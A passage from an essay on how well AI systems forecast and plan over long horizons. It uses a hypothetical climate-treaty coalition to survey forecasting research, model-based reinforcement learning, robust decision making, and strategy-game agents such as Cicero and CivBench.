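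He then estimates where the limit might be. Imagine questions that a market of skilled forecasters puts at 50%, and look only at the events that go on to happen. Alexander asks what probability the best possible AI would have given them on average:

- 54%, if AI improves on the best people by as much as markets improved on simple models in Reeves's study.
- 56%, if AI beats the top forecasting team, Samotsvety, by as much as that team claims to beat ordinary superforecasters.
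- 62%, if the best human forecasters are as far from perfect play as the best human chess players.

Alexander calls these calculations rough, and the chess comparison has no obvious connection to politics. The numbers are nevertheless larger than they look. If the AI's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that events given 64% happen 64% of the time, and they vary around the market's 50% with a variance of $v$, its average forecast for events that happen is

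$$0.5 + 2v.$$

An average of 54% therefore implies a variance of 0.02, or a typical difference of 14 percentage points from the market. The AI could split questions with a market probability of 50% into two halves, one with a 64% chance and the other with a 36% chance. For an average of 62%, the chances would be about 74% and 26%.

Suppose ten governments each appear to have a 50% chance of ratifying the treaty, and the coalition has to rely on five of them. If it picks at random, it can expect 2.5 ratifications. With the more cautious forecaster it can expect 3.2, and with the better one 3.7. Even a forecaster that only matched Alexander's lowest estimate would help the coalition a lot, as long as it kept its advantage when forecasting as far ahead as the coalition needs.

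The room for improvement probably also varies by subject. Alexander suggests that whether AI will take most jobs by 2050 may depend very little on chance, so someone who understood AI and economics perfectly could nearly answer the question. Current forecasters are bad at such questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the best human forecasters and the best AI systems have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics that year, and it had solved one by November. This failure suggests that a model that only matches superforecasters would do little to warn of changes they miss.

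### Why most questions resolve within months

Nearly all the evidence on AI forecasting concerns events weeks or months away. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), the average question resolved 38 days after the forecast. The coalition's ten-year horizon is about 96 times as long. The spring Metaculus questions, which included how many cars Tesla would deliver in one quarter, all resolved between January and May. ForecastBench also includes questions about the more distant future, but it began in 2024, so none of its results can yet cover much more than two years.

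Organizers of forecasting tournaments have good reasons to prefer questions that resolve soon. Developers replace their AI systems every few months, so a ten-year tournament that began now would end by scoring systems no longer in use. Questions that have already resolved are no substitute, because a model's training data may include the answers. Long-range human forecasts also take years to score, and Tetlock had to wait until 2022 to finish scoring forecasts from 1997.

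Prediction market prices for distant events can also stay wrong for a financial reason. Suppose a contract pays one dollar if the treaty takes effect within ten years, and it costs 50 cents. A trader who correctly believes that the chance is 60% expects to get 60 cents back in ten years. The same 50 cents in a savings account at 4% interest would grow to 74 cents. Unless the platform pays interest, the trader has no reason to correct the price.

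Some market evidence reaches further ahead. *The knowability of the future* examined about a million resolved contracts with horizons from hours to years and found their prices highly calibrated overall. The news site EconoTimes reports that the study also found systematic errors in some highly consequential areas. However, a forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell which treaties are likely to succeed.

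More long-range political forecasts are now on record. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes probabilities from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies, along with the AI systems' reasons. Researchers can score all of these forecasts on the same events, but only as the outcomes become known.

### From forecasts to the effects of actions

The political scientist Paul Poast, another of the commentators on Tetlock's long-range study, points out that officials need more than probabilities. An estimate that Iran has a 30% chance of declaring itself a nuclear power might interest them, but they would find it far more useful to know how that chance would change if the United States eased its sanctions or threatened to attack. Tetlock and colleagues agree that there is a wide gap between what forecasting researchers offer and what specialists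 in world politics need.

A conditional forecast estimates how likely one event is if another happens, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems around late 2025, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute told Alexander that they expected gradual improvement, and that AI was probably still behind the best superforecasters at conditional forecasting.

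Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead a planner. In Alexander's example, voters choose the Democrats in 2026 because the economy is already bad, and it stays bad in 2027. A forecaster would be right to say that a bad economy is more likely if the Democrats win, even though their victory would not cause it. The coalition's loans raise the same problem if they go mainly to governments that are already wavering.

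One remedy is to add many more conditions to the forecast. Alexander suggests that an AI could forecast the economy under each party for every combination of ten other facts, such as whether the country is at war. Ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human team but manageable for an AI. The method works only if the list includes everything that influences both the choice and the outcome, and leaves out anything the choice changes. For example, if the coalition compared only cases with the same parliamentary support after the loan, its comparison would exclude the main way the loan works.

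The coalition could also remove the problem by publicly committing to choose between a loan and a summit with a coin toss. The choice would then carry no information about the government, so the difference between the two conditional forecasts would estimate the difference in their effects. Few foreign ministries would accept this for an important decision, though they might when two offers look equally good.

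Scoring such estimates is harder than producing them, because we can observe only what followed the action actually taken. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) avoid this limit with ForecastBench-Sim, which uses Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which civilizations compete. A forecaster reads a report on the state of a game and answers questions about its future, and the program then continues the game. Researchers can load the same saved game twice, change one thing in one copy, and compare what follows. They can also choose how far ahead the forecasts look and generate as many rare disasters as they need.

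Freeciv has fixed rules and is surely easier to predict than the real world, so a good score there would not qualify a system to advise the coalition. Alexander hopes the game can still be used to measure how much accuracy a forecaster loses between ordinary questions and causal ones, because that loss may be similar in the game and the real world. Checking this would require real-world interventions with known effects.

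## Planning methods for imperfect models

Any model the treaty coalition could build would be wrong about much of the next ten years. Researchers who build planners for robots and games face the same problem on a smaller scale. They have found ways to plan despite known model errors, mostly by relying on shorter predictions or by keeping the planner away from situations where the model is unreliable.

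### Replanning and lookahead

RoboJEPA's robot arm replans after every action, starting from the real state instead of the model's prediction. If a political planner did the same each quarter, an error about this quarter wouldn't carry over into next quarter's plan. The planner would still have to choose each action with later steps in mind.

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters for language-model agents that answer questions by following links through a network of facts. All the agents used Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, but they chose links differently. Some took the best-looking link at each step. Others used beam search, which keeps several promising partial paths, or lookahead, which simulates where each link leads before choosing. As the number of links to the answer grew, accuracy fell quickly for agents that took the best-looking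 link, nearly as quickly for those using beam search, and more slowly for those using lookahead.

Early choices caused most of the damage. Agents without lookahead usually went wrong within the first few links and rarely recovered. All the agents did about equally well when Wang and colleagues forced them to start with a correct link, and all failed when the first link looked good but led nowhere. A government makes the same kind of mistake if it never concedes anything on farm subsidies because doing so looks like a loss this quarter.

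When it looked ahead and replanned after every action, the small model often beat GPT-4o, a much larger 2024 model that reasoned step by step. But the agents knew exactly where each link led. The experiment therefore shows the value of looking ahead with a correct model, and the coalition won't have one.

Deep search adds less when an agent has had a lot of practice. In 2021 Jessica Hamrick and colleagues at DeepMind varied how MuZero used search on control tasks, Atari games and a small version of Go. Search helped mainly during training, when it gave MuZero better examples to learn from, and by the end of training MuZero had learned much of what a search would find. Shallow searches did about as well as deep ones except on the hardest reasoning tasks, and search alone wasn't enough for MuZero to handle unfamiliar situations well. A coalition with one treaty to pass can't practise as MuZero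 did, so it has more to gain from looking ahead, although it has to do so with a worse model.

### Short rollouts from real states

A long task doesn't require long rollouts. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, trained simulated robots to walk and hop with a method that works like this:

1. The robot acts in its environment, and the program stores every state it visits.
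2. A model learns from these stored transitions.
3. The program picks stored states at random and runs the model forward from each for only a few steps.
4. The robot's policy improves by practising on these short rollouts, and the robot then uses the new policy to collect more data.

A rollout that starts halfway through a task can show what happens there without simulating the earlier steps. With a stretching factor of 1.1 per quarter, a four-quarter rollout from a real state has an error of at most 4.6 times the one-step error, compared with 443 times for a 40-quarter rollout.

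On a task with a four-legged robot, the method did as well after 300,000 real steps as a leading method without a model did after 3 million. Single-step rollouts gave much of the benefit. On a hopping task, the best schedule lengthened rollouts from one step to 15 during training. Rollouts of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but gave worse results, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from.

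Janner and colleagues first derived a worst-case formula which, taken literally, implied that the model should not be used at all. They had assumed that the model would become much less accurate as soon as the robot changed its behaviour. When they measured the error, it grew more slowly than they had assumed, and more slowly still for models trained on more data. When they put the measured growth into the formula, short rollouts were worthwhile as long as the model was accurate enough.

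The coalition could borrow the idea by starting its rollouts from moments in the history of other treaties, such as one that might have had 45 of its 60 ratifications when energy prices jumped. A model could simulate the following year from hundreds of these moments and learn which offers tend to help in which positions. But history provides no starting points for situations that diplomacy has never reached. The robot also had far more experience, since 300,000 steps at one per quarter would take 75,000 years.

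### How far to look ahead

A planner with a poor model can do better by ignoring the distant future, even when the distant future matters. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, explain why. They control the planning horizon with the discount $\gamma$, which makes later rewards count for less. A planner with a given $\gamma$ looks roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead. If the task's true value is $\gamma_{\text{true}}$ and the planner uses a smaller $\gamma$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its loss compared with the best possible policy is at most

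$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{true}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{true}})(1-\gamma)}\,R \;+\; \frac{2R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}.$$

Here $R$ is the largest possible reward per step, $n$ is the number of times each action appears in the data for each state, and $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that could be best for some version of the world's dynamics. The left-hand term is the loss from neglecting the future, which shrinks as $\gamma$ rises. The right-hand term is the loss from relying on a model learned from limited data, which grows as $\gamma$ rises and shrinks with more data. An intermediate horizon is therefore usually best, and the best horizon gets longer as data accumulate.

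The underlying problem is overfitting, which means mistaking accidents in the data for real patterns. A planner that considers only immediate rewards has just one candidate policy, barring ties, but a long horizon adds many more, and some of them will look good by luck.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated worlds with ten states and two actions each. The true $\gamma$ was 0.99, which corresponds to a horizon of about 100 steps. With between 5 and 50 short recordings to learn from, planners did best on average with a $\gamma$ below 0.65, a horizon of less than three steps. In another task, the planner had the exact rules but could run only a limited number of simulations. The fewer it could run, the shorter the best horizon was. The coalition would face both limits, since it has little data and each simulated campaign takes a lot of computation.

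But a short horizon can rule out whole strategies. With a $\gamma$ of 0.65 per quarter, a vote three years away counts for about 0.6% of its value, so the planner would almost never make a sacrifice now to win it. How much the planner loses by this depends on the task. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari identify features of a task's rewards and dynamics that limit the loss from looking only a short way ahead. For example, a planner could make good progress by pursuing the next few ratifications if each brought some benefit of its own, but it would need to look further ahead if everything depended on reaching 60.

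One horizon for every situation is also wasteful when the model is good at some things and bad at others. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, let the horizon vary from state to state. Their program compares the model's predictions with what really happened and learns to estimate $\hat{\mathcal{E}}(s,h)$, the total error that builds up over $h$ steps from state $s$. It then combines the value estimates from several horizons, giving each a weight proportional to

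$$\exp\!\left(-\hat{\mathcal{E}}(s,h)/\tau\right),$$

where $\tau$ sets how strongly error counts against a horizon. In one test, an agent had to find its way through a maze of four rooms with a model that was perfect in three of them and completely wrong in the fourth. Planning with a fixed horizon failed badly. The adaptive planner looked far ahead where the model was good and only a short way where it was bad, and it beat both the fixed-horizon planner and an agent with no model.

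A treaty planner could look four years ahead in a country with fixed election dates and stable parties, but only one year ahead where the government might fall at any time. It would need past forecasts and outcomes for both kinds of country, because it couldn't estimate the forecast error for a kind of politics that its data don't include.

### Model exploitation and ensembles

Even with replanning and shorter horizons, a planner can still pick a plan because the model overestimates its chance of success, a problem researchers call model exploitation. This happens even when the model is right on average. Suppose 1,000 plans all have a true success rate of 30%, and the model's estimates are off by a random amount, typically five percentage points. The highest estimate would be about 46%. With only ten plans, it would be about 38%.

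This illusion does little harm if all the plans are equally good, but rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose the model gives one plan in 1,000 a 95% chance of success when the true figure is 10%. A planner that compares ten randomly chosen plans has a 1% chance of finding such a plan. If it compares 1,000, the chance is 63%. A more thorough search can therefore produce a worse decision, and a planner that improves its plans step by step may move directly toward the plans the model overrates.

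A common defence against model error is to train an ensemble, which is a set of models each fitted to a different random sample of the same data. The models tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree where they are scarce, so disagreement is a sign that a prediction may be a guess. Suppose five models give a loan plan chances of success of 58%, 59%, 60%, 61% and 62%, and give a tariff plan 20%, 40%, 70%, 85% and 95%. The tariff plan has the higher average, 62% against 60%, but a planner that subtracts even a small penalty for disagreement will choose the loans.

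Janner and colleagues used an ensemble of models and picked one at random for each simulated step. Together with short rollouts, this seems to have kept policies from exploiting the model's errors. On the hopping task, policies' rewards in the model closely tracked their rewards in the real environment. Across all tasks, the model tended to underestimate real rewards.

Disagreement between different kinds of model can also show when a plan needs rethinking. Song and Cai paired a language agent with a small second model trained on real transitions. The agent chooses an action and lists the changes it predicts. A program compares this list with the second model's and prompts the agent to reconsider if they overlap too little. If the agent predicted that a loan would change the positions of Kenya, Peru and Chile, and the second model predicted changes in Peru, Chile, Ghana and Fiji, the lists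 would share two of the five countries named. On simulated planning tasks, the combination succeeded 83.8% of the time, compared with 66.8% for an agent that only replanned. The tests used a program that imitated GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model, so the gain may be smaller for current systems.

An ensemble can't reveal a mistake that all its models share. If the training databases don't record private promises between leaders, every model will miss them, and the models may all predict the same wrong outcome with high confidence. Penalizing disagreement also steers the planner towards familiar strategies, because the models disagree most about new ones. That makes the coalition safer, but less likely to find a strategy that experienced diplomats would have missed.

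### Several steps at once

Most world models learn to predict one step ahead, although planners use them for many. Benechehab, Paolo and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-timestep Models for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a one-step model on the whole rollout instead. If the rollout has $h$ steps, training reduces the weighted sum

$$\sum_{j=1}^{h} \alpha_j \, \mathcal{L}_j,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_j$ measures the error after $j$ steps and $\alpha_j$ is its weight. The choice of weights matters a great deal. With equal weights, the large errors at long range dominate. Training only on the two-step error made one-step predictions worse. Weights that shrink by a constant factor with each step worked best. In a simulated task of swinging up a pole and balancing it on a cart, these models were much more accurate over long horizons, especially when the measurements were noisy. Planning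 results were at least as good as with ordinary training.

Benechehab and colleagues also trained models that jump many steps in a single prediction. Over a horizon of 100 steps, models with longer jumps were generally more accurate because they fed fewer of their own predictions back in as inputs. But a planner can't use these models directly if it needs the states in between. A model that predicts a treaty's membership in ten years might miss a two-year crisis that would bankrupt the coalition.

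Coarse steps also make the search much smaller. If the coalition chose among five policies once a year instead of five actions every quarter, it would have $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, ten-year plans to compare. The coalition could choose a yearly policy with a coarse model and plan the next few offers with a quarterly model. This is close to Kosoy's proposal to plan from the slowest processes to the fastest.

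Both methods need long stretches of data. Seventy-five years of a country's history contain 300 quarters but only seven separate decades.

### Steering without a long forecast

A driver can keep a car in its lane on a windy day without being able to predict a single gust. Small, repeated corrections can do the same for some political quantities. Let $x_t$ be the gap between public support for the treaty and the coalition's target, $w_t$ a random shock of typically one point, and $u_t$ the effect of the coalition's campaign that quarter:

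$$x_{t+1} = 1.1\,x_t + w_t - u_t.$$

By this formula, the typical gap after 40 quarters without a campaign would be 99 points, so a forecast of support in year ten would be worthless. If the coalition measures and removes the gap every quarter, the gap never exceeds the latest shock, which is typically one point. The coalition can't predict the shocks any better than before, but it removes each one before it can grow.

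The model behind the corrections can be quite poor. If every campaign has only half the effect the coalition expects, the typical gap rises from 1 point to 1.2. The method works as long as the real effect is between about 10% and 190% of the predicted one. Unlike a forecaster, the coalition doesn't need to know what will happen in year ten, only the direction and rough size of its influence. But if it is wrong about the direction, every correction makes the gap larger.

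Delay is a more serious problem. If the coalition sees support figures a year late, even perfect corrections leave a typical gap of 2.8 points, and a two-year delay raises it to 4.7 points. Both results assume that the coalition has an accurate model for estimating the present gap from old figures. If it treated the year-old figure as current, support would swing back and forth, and the swings would grow faster than the gap would have grown with no campaign. So a planner needs a forecast that covers at least the delay in its data, though not necessarily its whole strategy.

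The coalition's influence is also limited. If it can change support by at most one point per quarter, it can't close a gap of more than ten points, because a gap that large grows by at least as much as the coalition can remove. Some events, such as a lost referendum, may push the gap past ten points in a single day.

Monetary policy also relies on frequent correction. Economic forecasts are reliable only over short periods, but American inflation averaged close to 2% between the mid-1990s and 2020, while the Federal Reserve adjusted interest rates several times a year. Economists disagree about how much of this was luck, and inflation rose to about 9% in 2022 before the corrections took effect.

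The 1987 Montreal Protocol originally required countries to halve their use of the main chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Negotiators didn't have to predict the science or the cost of substitutes, because the treaty included regular reviews. As the evidence grew and substitutes improved, governments agreed in 1990 to end production by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries brought their deadline forward to 1996. This is good evidence that a long political effort can succeed without a detailed long-range plan, though cheap substitutes made the task easier than cutting carbon emissions.

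### No resets and unclear rewards

Many methods for language agents depend on undoing mistakes. *Failure Recovery via Belief Updates and World Modeling for Long-Horizon Agents* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for computer tasks in which the cause of a failure may lie many steps back. The system keeps a list of possible explanations and repairs. When a repair fails, it restores an earlier version of the work but keeps the evidence, which can change the priority of related repairs. On 113 tasks, this raised the average score by 5.1 percentage points compared with letting the agent continue.

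The coalition can keep a similar record of which explanations have failed, but it can't restore a government's trust after a clumsy threat. Its best substitutes for undoing mistakes are small trials and reversible steps. For example, it could offer one government a one-year loan before offering ten-year loans to twenty. A planner could also score plans higher if they leave more options open, though the coalition would then act more slowly.

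Rewards are also harder to measure for a treaty than for a robot reaching a target, because a treaty's success may take decades to judge. Planners can use a measure of progress instead, but it may be misleading. Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 2002, missed its target and announced its withdrawal in 2011. A planner that counted ratifications would have recorded Canada as a success for nine years. It could also raise its score by weakening the treaty until every country was willing to ratify it.

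A simpler version of this problem arises in games where victory comes only after hundreds of turns. For *CivBench*, a test based on the strategy game Civilization V, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) train models to estimate each player's chance of victory from the state of the game on each turn. A coalition could use a similar running estimate to judge its progress. But the models learn from completed games, and very few global climate campaigns have finished.

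### Robust decision making

When nobody knows which model is right, a planner can look for a plan that is acceptable under all the plausible ones. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, developed this approach, called robust decision making, and described it in the 2003 book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. Analysts simulate each plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, look for the conditions in which it fails, and revise it, often by adding a response to an early warning sign.

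Suppose the coalition has three models of how governments react to threats, and gets these chances of success:

| Plan | Threats work well | Threats work a little | Threats cause a backlash | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | 70% | 50% | 5% | 35 points |
| Loans | 60% | 35% | 40% | 15 points |
| Loans first, tariffs later | 58% | 42% | 33% | 12 points |

Each regret is the gap between a plan and the best plan under the same model. If the coalition gives the models probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, tariffs have the best average, at 51%. The mixed plan averages 48% and is not the best under any model, but it is never more than 12 points behind the best plan. If the coalition trusts its probabilities, it should expect to give up about three points for this protection.

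The table also implies that tariffs stop having the best average once the chance of a backlash exceeds about 25%, if the other two models keep their relative weights. The coalition therefore most needs to find out whether that chance is above or below 25%, which its experts may be able to judge even if they can't estimate it exactly.

Lempert and David Groves, also of RAND, applied the method to a water agency in southern California. They found that its existing plan did badly if the climate became drier, imported water became scarcer and less rain soaked into the ground. Plans that added new measures when warning signs appeared did better across the range of futures. This is a useful precedent for slow, uncertain policy, although the climate doesn't react to a water agency's plans the way rival governments would react to a political strategy.

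Robust planning still depends on which models the analysts include. If one model is absurdly pessimistic, a planner that minimizes its largest regret across the models may give up a great deal to guard against something that will never happen.

### Diplomacy and Civilization

Strategy games test planning against rivals, and they have clear results and can be replayed from the start. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe and negotiate in private before everyone moves at once. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played in an online league where the other players did not know it was an AI. Over 40 games against 82 people, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

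Cicero used replanning and a form of protection against model exploitation. It predicted every player's moves from the board and the conversation, chose its own moves, wrote messages to support them, and revised its plan as new messages arrived. A program that learns only by playing against copies of itself can come to expect behaviour that people never show. Cicero's designers therefore tied its predictions to human play. Roughly, the probability of a move $a$ was

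$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\,\exp\!\left(Q(a)/\lambda\right),$$

where $\tau(a)$ is the probability that a person would choose it, $Q(a)$ is its expected payoff and $\lambda$ sets how closely to follow people. With a large $\lambda$, the program imitates human players. With a small one, it pursues the payoff even if the move is strange.

Cicero is good evidence that a program can plan among several negotiating rivals. But it learned from more than 40,000 human games with messages, and each game lasted hours rather than years. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues later ran about two dozen more games (*More Victories, Less Cooperation*, 2024) and found that Cicero could consistently outplay people but was weak at deception and persuasion. Its success therefore depended more on choosing moves than on persuading others to help.

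In *CivBench*, a test from September 2026, Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) had four general-purpose language models play a longer game, Civilization VI, against its built-in opponents. This test is separate from the Civilization V test of the same name. A game can last more than 300 turns, and a player can win in six ways, including by science, conquest or diplomacy. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.5. They received written advice on strategy and kept a diary of their plans.

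The models won only 3 of 23 games, all by science and all on the easier of two maps. That is too few to rank them, and one model played only once. The records of their actions are more informative, because the program showed the models only the information they requested. The models were advised to check every 20 turns how close each rival was to winning, but they checked only every 30 to 75 turns. In all 20 defeats, a check would have revealed the threat at least 20 turns before the end. In eight of those games, the model didn't check during the last 20 turns.

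The models also often failed to carry out their own plans. Andrews and colleagues followed 142 specific commitments from the diaries, such as founding a second city. The models carried out between 48% and 66% of them within ten turns, with partly completed commitments counted as half. Some of the shortfall may have been due to sensible changes of plan, which the measure can't distinguish from neglect. The study doesn't establish that more frequent checks would have prevented any of the defeats.

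These failures are still relevant to the coalition, since replanning can't correct an error that nobody has looked for. A better world model wouldn't have helped a player that didn't check whether its rival was about to win. Andrews and colleagues suggest that regular automatic checks and a list of unfinished commitments might help, but they haven't tested either. Stronger models have come out since, so the win rate is probably out of date.
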